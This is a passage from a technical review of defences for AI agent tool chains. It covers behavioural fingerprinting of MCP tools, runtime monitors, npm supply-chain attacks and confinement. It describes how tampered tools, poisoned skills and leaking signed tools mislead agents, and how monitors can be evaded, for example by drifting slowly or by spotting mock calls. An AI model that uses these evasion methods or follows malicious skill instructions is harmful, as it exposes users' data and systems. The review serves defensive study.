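The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For m independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2mε²). If every candidate's average is off by less than γ/2, no impostor can appear nearer than the genuine tool. Setting ε to γ/2 and adding the probabilities for all n + k candidates gives the formula.

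With nine candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(360), or about 5.886. If γ is 0.5, m must exceed 8 × 5.886 ≈ 47.1, so 48 inputs are enough. If γ is 0.2, m must exceed 50 × 5.886 ≈ 294.3, so 295 are enough. Doubling the number of candidates to 18 raises the requirement for γ = 0.5 only from 48 inputs to 53. But every candidate must process every input, so 48 inputs and nine candidates require 432 calls.

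The margin depends on how the software compares answers. An impostor that changes only the price in each four-field answer has a margin of 0.25, which requires 189 inputs. A simpler test that scores any difference as 1 would give it a margin of 1, which requires 12.

When a supplier changes its own server, the shop has only one candidate and no rival to compare it with. ProbeID then accepts the server if its average distance is at most

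s + √(ln(2/δ)/(2m))

where s is the distance between two runs of the genuine tool on the same inputs. For a stable tool with 512 test inputs, the limit is 0.06. For one with seven inputs it is 0.51, so an altered tool could get three of the seven completely wrong and still pass.

The bound assumes randomly drawn inputs and independent comparisons. Stateful tools break the second assumption because their answers depend on earlier calls. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that added 1 at every call. On a server that was already running, the genuine counter no longer matched its record, and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When the researchers started a fresh server for each set of inputs, ProbeID identified the genuine counter every time. The answers within each set still depended on one another, so the proof does not cover this result. The shop can restart a package on its own machine,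 but it usually cannot reset a supplier's server.

### Results on recorded answers

The main benchmark uses recorded answers from real online services. Chen and colleagues gave each genuine tool up to eight impostors with the same description. Each impostor either changed the values in the answers or left out a field. With nine candidates, ProbeID picked the genuine tool in 95.6% of 450 cases. Three methods that chose by description picked it 11.1% of the time, the one-in-nine rate of guessing. Pinning the definition's hash also did no better than chance, because every impostor had the approved definition.

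This benchmark was not a hard test of behaviour. On a larger set of cases, checking whether answers were identical tied with ProbeID at 95.2%. A test that looked only at the type and length of each answer scored 92.7%. The proof does not cover the headline 95.6%, because that figure comes from a version that always had to choose, using at most 12 inputs per case in a fixed order. With the refusal rule and thresholds based on the theory, ProbeID made a choice in only 69 of the 450 cases, all of them correct.

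ProbeID's distance is more useful when honest answers vary. In a test that added ten changing fields the canonicaliser did not recognise, the exact comparison fell to 8.3% while ProbeID scored 95.0%. The canonicaliser can also remove evidence, because it drops fields with certain names, including `date` and `id`. If a refund tool returned its payment date in a field called `date`, an impostor could change every date unnoticed.

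### Altered tools in a working agent

Chen and colleagues then tested an agent on 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, medical calculations and scientific computing. They replaced each server with an altered one that had the same name and definitions. Afterwards, they sent the agent's calls to the genuine servers to find out which answers were wrong. They counted a task as tainted if the agent received at least one wrong value.

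| Comparison | Test inputs per tool | Wrong answers received | Tainted tasks | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| ProbeID's distance | Up to 32 | 35 | 13 of 16 | 8,398 |
| ProbeID's distance | Up to 512 | 20 | 9 of 16 | 126,428 |
| Exact comparison | Up to 32 | 22 | 8 of 16 | 8,412 |

The exact comparison did about as well as ProbeID's full check and used a fifteenth of the calls. It suits these tools because they give the same answer every time. A difference of one task in single runs does not show that the exact comparison protects better. Neither method refused a genuine tool.

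The agent's task success on the benchmark was 100% with and without the altered servers, so a company that measured only completed tasks would not have noticed the damage. The same language model acted as agent and judge, which makes the scores weaker evidence, but the comparison with the genuine servers does not depend on those scores.

In ProbeID's full check, all 20 remaining wrong answers came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a stored table of numbers, which the caller identifies by name. The test inputs used invented names, so the genuine and altered versions both reported that no such table existed. The other tool converts several measurements at once. The software could generate only seven different inputs for it, and none used an altered conversion. For both tools, the distance between the genuine and altered versions was exactly 0 on every test input, so the altered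 versions would always pass, however many inputs the software drew from the bank.

### Eleven weeks of unchanged versions

To see how much tools change without an attack, Chen and colleagues recorded answers from 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers. They repeated exactly the same inputs 11 times over 11 weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the servers' version numbers stayed the same:

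- Three weather tools returned new weather data.
- A tool that recommends pages of AWS documentation drifted from a distance of 0.10 after one day to 1.00 by day 55. The researchers attribute this to the online service behind the tool but could not identify the cause.
- Three tools worded their error messages differently after the researchers reinstalled them at the same versions. The servers rely on a development kit that accepts a wide range of versions of a validation library, and the reinstallation fetched a different one.

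None of these changes is evidence of an attack, and the weather tools were working correctly. The shop's ordinary fingerprint, which covers installed files, could have caught the library change, and a full lockfile could have prevented it. Only the AWS tool changed in an unexplained way that a hash of the local configuration would have missed. The researchers chose servers with reputable publishers and tools that were safe to call, so the rate of 7 in 59 can't be generalised to all MCP tools.

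The exact comparison, applied to the final week's answers with at most 32 inputs per tool, refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had just one recorded input, which is too few for the rule ever to refuse a tool.

### Limits of testing by answers

ProbeID can catch a tool that starts giving false information, but it cannot detect a side effect that leaves the answers unchanged, such as copying the shop's data. A behavioural fingerprint of postmark-mcp would still have matched, because the blind copy did not appear in the tool's response.

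A malicious tool can also misbehave only on certain inputs. If it answers correctly on a share ρ of inputs, the probability that none of m random inputs reveals the difference is ρ^m. When ρ is 0.9, 29 inputs bring this below 5%, but when ρ is 0.99, it takes 299. Even if one input does draw a wrong answer, that may not raise the average distance enough for a refusal. In a separate study of 38 read-only tools, the researchers altered the answers to about one input in 20. With 512 test inputs, ProbeID still accepted the altered version of 14 of the 22 tools that ran locally and had enough different inputs.

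The sample has to be secret because an attacker who knows the test inputs can make a server answer those correctly and change its behaviour on all others. In the researchers' tests, a fixed set of inputs never exposed such a server. Repeated checks gradually reveal the bank of test inputs, and the full check in the agent experiment sent the whole bank every time. Secrecy also does not help if the input that triggers the changed behaviour is not in the bank. The researchers caught an altered tool that gave out protected data in return for any password-like token, but they acknowledge that a version accepting only the attacker's own token would have passed.

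As with a configuration fingerprint, the record must come from a clean tool. If the tool was already compromised when the record was made, ProbeID will accept its false answers and reject a repaired version.

Testing also takes time and produces alarms about legitimate updates. Recording the banks for the four servers in the agent experiment took 76,174 calls. A full check took less than a second for a local tool and about four minutes for one that queried a public weather service. In the study of read-only tools, ProbeID refused all 16 tools whose answers changed when the researchers merely reworded the error messages. A stricter rule, which they added after seeing the results, caught the alterations that affected one input in 20, but it also refused every legitimate update they tested that changed a tool's answers. After each such refusal, the shop would have to inspect the tool and record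 a new bank.

Some tools cannot be tested this way. Checking `send_email` with 48 inputs would send 48 emails, and checking a payment tool could move real money. Chen and colleagues called only read-only tools and isolated copies. The shop could ask its supplier for a test account, but a malicious supplier could make the tool behave properly only on that account.

A tool's own labels are only hints about whether it is safe to call, and many tools have none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found no labels on 26.0% of 98,291 tools offered by remote servers. In Afsar's sample of servers that run locally, the share was 58.8%.

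### Learning from real calls

A monitor that checks the answers to real calls does not need any test inputs. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, built one called SHIELD, which sits between the agent and the server. It learns what normal answers look like from the first calls in a session, then checks later answers in three stages:

1. It looks for suspicious field names and for data that has gone missing.
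2. It compares numbers, fields and the amount of data with the earlier answers.
3. It asks a language model whether the answer is plausible for the task and consistent with an earlier example.

The researchers tested six models on 360 tasks. Each server returned genuine answers at first, then began altering them without changing its tool definitions. The attacks succeeded in 69.5% of cases without SHIELD and 42.7% with it. SHIELD also flagged 7.7% of harmless calls. Some of its first-stage rules came from the researchers' list of attacks, so it may do worse against attacks not on that list.

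SHIELD worked best when the altered data looked unusual. It did poorly when a server returned genuine data about the wrong thing. These attacks still succeeded in 74.0% of cases, down from 90.6%. If the shop asked about one customer's order and received another customer's real record, every field would look normal. ProbeID could catch such a swap if the swap affected inputs in the bank, because ProbeID has the correct answers to those inputs.

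Like ProbeID, the monitor needs the tool to behave honestly at first. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also warn that an attacker could change the answers slowly enough to keep each step below the alarm threshold. They argue that the honest phase makes agents more trusting, but the 69.5% does not establish this because they leave tests of different switching points to future work.

False data was a greater danger in these tests than attempts to steal secrets. When a server suddenly tried to make the agent reveal passwords or keys, the attack succeeded in at most 11.4% of cases with any model, even without SHIELD.

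*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a tool's behaviour with its description, so it does not need a trusted record. It sends mock calls before the agent uses a server, and a language model judges whether the responses fit the description. Against 16 rug pulls, the mock calls alone caught between 2.4% and 55.0%, depending on the model. The calls carry a flag that marks them as mock, so a malicious server could recognise them and respond harmlessly.

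Two further checks raised MCPShield's detection rate to between 78.5% and 97.5%. It runs the server in isolation and records effects such as access to files and network addresses, and it periodically reviews past calls for changes. Isolation can reveal side effects that never appear in an answer, but only if the shop runs the server itself. It might still miss a blind copy, which travels to the mail service in the same request as the email. MCPShield also rejected between 2.4% and 29.4% of harmless servers, depending on the model.

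Descriptions are often inaccurate for innocent reasons, so they are a poor standard for detecting malice. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) found at least one mismatch between declared and actual capabilities in 80.0% of 49,943 agent skills, and attributed 81.1% of the mismatches to developer oversight.

### Fingerprints of model endpoints

The shop can apply the same idea to its model provider, although a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares whole sets of answers. Every few hours, its system sends 800 short requests, turns the answers into vectors and tests whether two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

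In controlled tests, the system detected a switch to a different model, a new version or a compressed copy at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Such checks could reveal the unannounced model changes that KYA's hash misses.

Honest providers can trigger alarms too. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies hosting the same version of the model Kimi K2. DeepInfra triggered an alarm at nearly every check, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. The next month, another host, Parasail, confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

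A fingerprint can stay stable even when someone is interfering with the connection. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) notes that behavioural evidence cannot authenticate the whole path to a remote model. A malicious gateway could pass the 800 test requests through untouched and tamper only with real tool calls.

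## Experiments on signed and clean-looking malicious releases

Testing a tool's answers does not show who supplied the tool. The shop can check the supplier with signatures and provenance attestations, but neither shows whether the software is safe. In 2026, attackers released malicious packages with genuine attestations, and researchers built signed tools that leaked data while otherwise working normally. In such cases the shop needs confinement, which limits what a component can access, regardless of its code.

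### What a signature and an attestation prove

If the developer of the shop's email integration signs each release, the signature shows who published it, but it covers any hidden code along with the rest of the package.

A provenance attestation also records where the package came from. When a project publishes from GitHub Actions, GitHub gives the running job a short-lived identity token, which the job uses to obtain a signing certificate. The resulting attestation identifies the source repository, the workflow and the service that built the package.

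An impostor cannot obtain an attestation for a repository that someone else controls. For example, the developer of postmark-mcp could not have obtained one that named Postmark's repository.

The SLSA standard defines levels of protection for builds. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record of it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent the code being built from accessing the signing credentials.

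### Shai-Hulud packages with valid attestations

Shai-Hulud is a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports that in September 2025 the first version stole a token for publishing npm packages, added itself to every package the token gave access to, and republished them.

On 11 May 2026, attackers used a new version against TanStack, a family of packages for building web applications. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). This was part of the campaign that also hit the OpenSearch client. SLSA (2026), the project that maintains the standard, traces how the attackers obtained valid attestations:

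1. They made their own copy of a TanStack repository and proposed a change to the original. A misconfigured workflow ran the code in their proposal with the original project's privileges.
2. This code put malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the project's release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the malicious files.
4. The malicious code took the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages directly to npm.

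Akamai reports that a maintainer unknowingly started the release eight hours later by merging an ordinary change. Because the token was genuine, the attestations were also genuine. They correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service, so a customer who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

Snyk and StepSecurity, a security company quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, both described the attestations as SLSA Level 3. If they were right, even a strict build standard would have failed. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but its published requirements support the argument. The attackers needed one build to alter another's cache and a build step to read the signing token, and Level 3 forbids both.

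SC Media's commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes how, in August 2026, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a popular caching library, and added malicious code to the project itself. GitHub then built that code and correctly attested to its source. Level 3 of the standard would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the build. The worm spread to more than 1,280 packages within hours.

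Other evidence could have exposed some of these releases. Both workflow runs that published the malicious TanStack packages ended in failure, so SLSA suggests raising an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. An independent party could also rebuild each package from its source and compare the results. A clean rebuild of TanStack would have differed from the malicious packages, but a rebuild of keyv would have included the attacker's code, so keyv's customers would have needed evidence that a second person had reviewed the change. The latest version of the SLSA standard includes a way to record such reviews.

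A fingerprint of installed packages would have changed in both cases, and pinning the previous versions would have kept the malicious ones out. Akamai reports that the May version of the worm also added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, so it stayed on a machine after the user removed the package. A fingerprint that covered those settings could have revealed the infection even though the package's attestation was valid.

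Automatic malware scanning is not a reliable substitute. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the security company Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud program in four new npm releases that had got past the registry's scanning.

### Compromised releases that lacked an attestation

A provenance check works better when attackers steal an account but cannot use the project's release process. On 31 March 2026, someone took over a maintainer's account and published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used library for web requests. They left the source code of axios 1.14.1 unchanged but added a dependency that installed remote-control malware.

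Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* compares the registry's records for versions 1.14.0 and 1.14.1. GitHub Actions published 1.14.0 through npm's trusted publishing system, which links a package to a particular workflow. Version 1.14.1 had no trusted publishing record and came directly from the maintainer's account, whose email address had changed. SafeDep's *axios Compromised* adds that the project's repository contained no version labelled 1.14.1. Customers could have noticed these discrepancies without analysing the malware, as with the missing `gitHead` field in the MemTensor releases.

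The package manager pnpm can make this comparison automatically. It distinguishes three levels of evidence: trusted publishing, a provenance attestation alone, and neither (pnpm, 2025). pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* describes an optional setting that makes pnpm reject any release with weaker evidence than earlier ones. The setting would have blocked axios 1.14.1 but not the malicious TanStack packages, whose evidence was as strong as before. By default, pnpm also waits a day before installing any new version, which would have blocked the malicious axios releases because they were available for only about three hours.

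Comparing the second malicious release, 0.30.4, with only the earlier 0.x releases might have found nothing unusual, because the project still published its older 0.x versions with a long-lived token. Comparing it with every earlier axios release would have flagged it, but could also flag an honest 0.x release. aube's *Trust policy downgrades*, a guide to a similar check in another package manager, lists such parallel versions and releases that a maintainer publishes by hand among the harmless causes of an alarm.

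### Skills that are malicious from the start

Checking updates cannot help when the first version is malicious, and OX Security's figures suggest this is common among malicious MCP servers. Agent skills are a difficult case because a skill can direct an agent to do harm without containing an obvious attack. Two research teams tested such skills in 2026.

Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, hid malicious steps in examples in skill documentation. Coding agents tend to treat these examples as the correct way to do a task, so an agent may copy a malicious step into its own code and run it, even though nothing in the skill directly tells it to.

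The researchers used a language model to expand 81 hand-written skills into 1,070. They tested every skill with eight combinations of agent program and model, asking the agent to do a routine task each time. Depending on the combination, the agent wrote the malicious code, whether or not it also ran it, in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, and ran it in 2.3% to 27.1%. For some models, the results varied widely with the agent program. GLM-4.7 ran the code in 2.4% of cases in Claude Code but 27.1% in OpenHands, which relied on the model's own training for protection.

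Some of these rates are too low because the researchers included runs that ended in technical errors in the totals, and in two of the combinations these were more than 60% of the runs. With MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands, the agent ran the malicious code in 72% of the runs that finished (273 of 380), compared with the reported 25.5%.

A static scanner, which examines files without running them, caught 90.7% of the attacks. About 2.5% got past both the scanner and the models' own safeguards.

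In *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 skills that contained only ordinary prose, presented as rules the agent had to follow. The agent wrote the harmful code itself. The researchers combined each skill with 50 harmless tasks and tested the resulting 600 cases on three models in three agent programs. Attempts to steal secrets succeeded in 28.0% to 77.7% of cases, and attempts to run an attacker's code succeeded in 2.7% to 67.3%.

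Two scanners flagged none of the original 12 skills, although they flagged 91.6% and 99.8% of skills made with Qu and colleagues' method. The researchers designed the original skills to avoid such scanners, which makes this result less surprising. With only 12 skills, the result is also weak evidence of how the scanners would perform against other attackers.

Liu, Hu and colleagues conclude that better-aligned models are more vulnerable because they follow rules more faithfully, but their results support this for only one of the two attacks. GPT-5.4 mini, their main example of a well-aligned model, leaked secrets most often (62.1% on average) but ran the attacker's code less than half as often as MiniMax-M2.7 (30.6% against 64.4%).

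Both studies begin with a malicious skill already loaded, so their rates do not show how often users install one. Liu, Hu and colleagues let agents in their test environment connect to the attacker's server, and they acknowledge that a company's firewall might have stopped some of the attacks.

### A signed tool that leaks to a permitted destination

A firewall rule like this is a form of confinement. It follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give each component only the access its job requires. The shop's email integration, for example, needs to contact the mail service but not the rest of the internet.

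However, a list of permitted destinations does not control what a tool sends to them. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, show this with a signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. The service is allowed to see a company's invoices but not its salary records. Hidden code in the tool can break this rule in two ways.

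In the first, the tool keeps data across calls. It handles a salary sheet in one call and secretly stores a copy. When the agent later asks it to read an invoice, the tool adds the salary sheet to its request to the service. Restarting the tool after every call would prevent this.

In the second, the tool mixes data within one call. The agent gives it an invoice to read and a salary sheet for reference, and the hidden code sends both to the service. Restarting the tool would not help, because both documents arrive together.

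In each case, the signature is valid, the destination is on the list and the agent gets the correct text. The attacker can collect the data if they control the service or can read what it receives.

The researchers tested the first attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, an open-source program from Meta that restricts the files and network addresses a tool can use. With its strongest controls switched on, MCPGuard blocked every attempt to connect to an unlisted address. But the malicious tool leaked salary data through the permitted service in every trial, under all seven configurations. MCPGuard's guarantees do not cover the content of permitted requests, so the leak was not a fault in the program.

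The team then used a language model to produce 91 more malicious versions of another tool. A destination allowlist stopped all 71 that sent data to an attacker's server and none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted one, as one would expect from its design. The researchers chose the mix of attacks, so the 78% the allowlist stopped overall does not indicate how well allowlists work in practice.

Inspecting the tools beforehand did not reliably find the hidden code either. The researchers wrote 52 malicious releases by hand. A static scan flagged only one of them after the researchers disguised the code, and a trial with three calls flagged 28.

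### How germline execution works

Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which controls what data each running copy of a tool receives. A company gives every item of data x a set of labels, ℓ(x), and every destination d a set of labels it may see, c(d). An item may go to a destination only if

ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

If an invoice has the label "finance" and a salary sheet has the label "hr", a text-extraction service allowed to see only "finance" may receive the invoice alone. An agent allowed to see both labels may receive both documents. A call then works as follows:

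1. Before the tool receives any data, the agent platform checks its signature and starts it in a restricted process, called the germline. This process loads the tool's code but never holds users' data.
2. For each call, the platform groups the possible recipients by the items they may see. It does this without reading the items' contents.
3. It makes a temporary copy of the germline for each group and gives the copy only that group's items.
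4. A trusted program called the broker handles all network traffic. It delivers a request to a destination only if the request comes from the copy made for that destination.
5. The platform deletes each copy when its work is done. If the tool needs to remember something, it must store it through the broker, which keeps the labels attached.

In the example, the first copy receives only the invoice and sends it to the service. The second receives both documents and returns a result to the agent. If hidden code in the second copy tries to send the salary sheet to the service, the broker does not deliver the request. The broker also detects that the two copies made different requests and records this as possible evidence that the tool is malicious.

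The researchers prove that the requests a destination receives cannot depend on the contents of items it may not see. The proof covers any code the tool might contain, so the platform does not have to recognise malicious code. It does require several assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker.
- The germline has never held users' data.
- The operating system's kernel, the broker, the company's labels and the signature check are all correct.
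- The call's arguments and the names of its items contain nothing secret.
- Any reply from a destination may contain everything that destination is allowed to see, and the broker labels it accordingly.

The proof does not cover information that a tool leaks through the timing of its requests. The assumption about arguments would matter to the shop, because the text of a refund email is an argument of `send_email`. To protect that text, the shop would have to pass it as a labelled item instead.

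### Results and cost

Aun and colleagues ran 51 attacks three times against each of six defences. They planted unique strings in the protected data and counted a leak whenever one reached a destination that was not allowed to receive it.

| Defence | Runs with a leak, out of 153 |
|---|---|
| Signature check with a pinned publisher key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with labels on the tool's output | 108 (70.6%) |
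| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
| Germline execution with one copy holding all the data | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

The zero applies only to attacks the researchers wrote themselves. Their detector could decode several common encodings but might have missed a leak in an unusual one. The proof covers such leaks if its assumptions hold for the prototype.

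The first row does not test version pinning. Pinning a publisher's key allows every release the publisher signs, including malicious updates. Each of the five main test servers had a clean version 1.0.0, and the hidden code arrived in later releases. Every malicious update would have had a different fingerprint from the clean package.

Germline execution was fast enough for ordinary use. A call that needed one copy took between 10 and 49 milliseconds, 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. The copies run one after another, so a call that needed three took about 97 milliseconds. In the harmless test session, 31 of 33 calls needed only one copy. Across 780 calls, four official MCP servers gave the same results with Germline as without it, except for the current time, but their typical response time rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds. A complete task with a language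 model took a median of 2.04 seconds, compared with 1.81 to 1.97 seconds under the other defences.

### Limits of confinement

Fingerprinting checks whether a part has changed, while confinement limits the harm a part can do, changed or not. Confinement could therefore keep a tool away from salary records even if the tool was malicious from the start. It also protects a company whose staff approve a harmful update without reading it.

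But germline execution controls where data goes and doesn't check whether an action is wanted. A tool with permission to edit the shop's database could delete every help article without sending secret data anywhere. The researchers say such commands need separate controls. The shop could give the search tool a database account that can read but not delete, and require an employee's approval for large refunds.

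The blind copy in postmark-mcp is also mainly a problem of unwanted action. The mail service has to receive the email, so a destination allowlist would permit the request. Germline execution would probably permit it too if the shop let the mail service see the message, because the attacker's address is not protected data. The shop could instead reject any email with a recipient other than the customer. This check would have to inspect the tool's own request to the mail service, not the model's call to `send_email`.

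Confinement can also let false information through. The "Format passages" node could change the refund period from 30 days to 14 without revealing anything to an outsider. A confined shipping tool can still return the wrong price, and only a check on its answers could detect this.

A company cannot run a supplier's remote server inside its own germline, but it can limit what it sends to the server and treat every reply as if it might contain anything the server has been allowed to see. In one test, this approach stopped a remote tool's leaks but blocked three public posts by a harmless tool, whereas ordinary labels blocked one.

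Confinement also depends on rules that somebody must write and keep correct. If the shop labels a salary sheet as public, germline execution will allow it to be sent anywhere. An intruder who can edit the labels or the list of permitted destinations can remove the protection without changing the tool, so the shop's configuration fingerprint should cover both the labels and the list.
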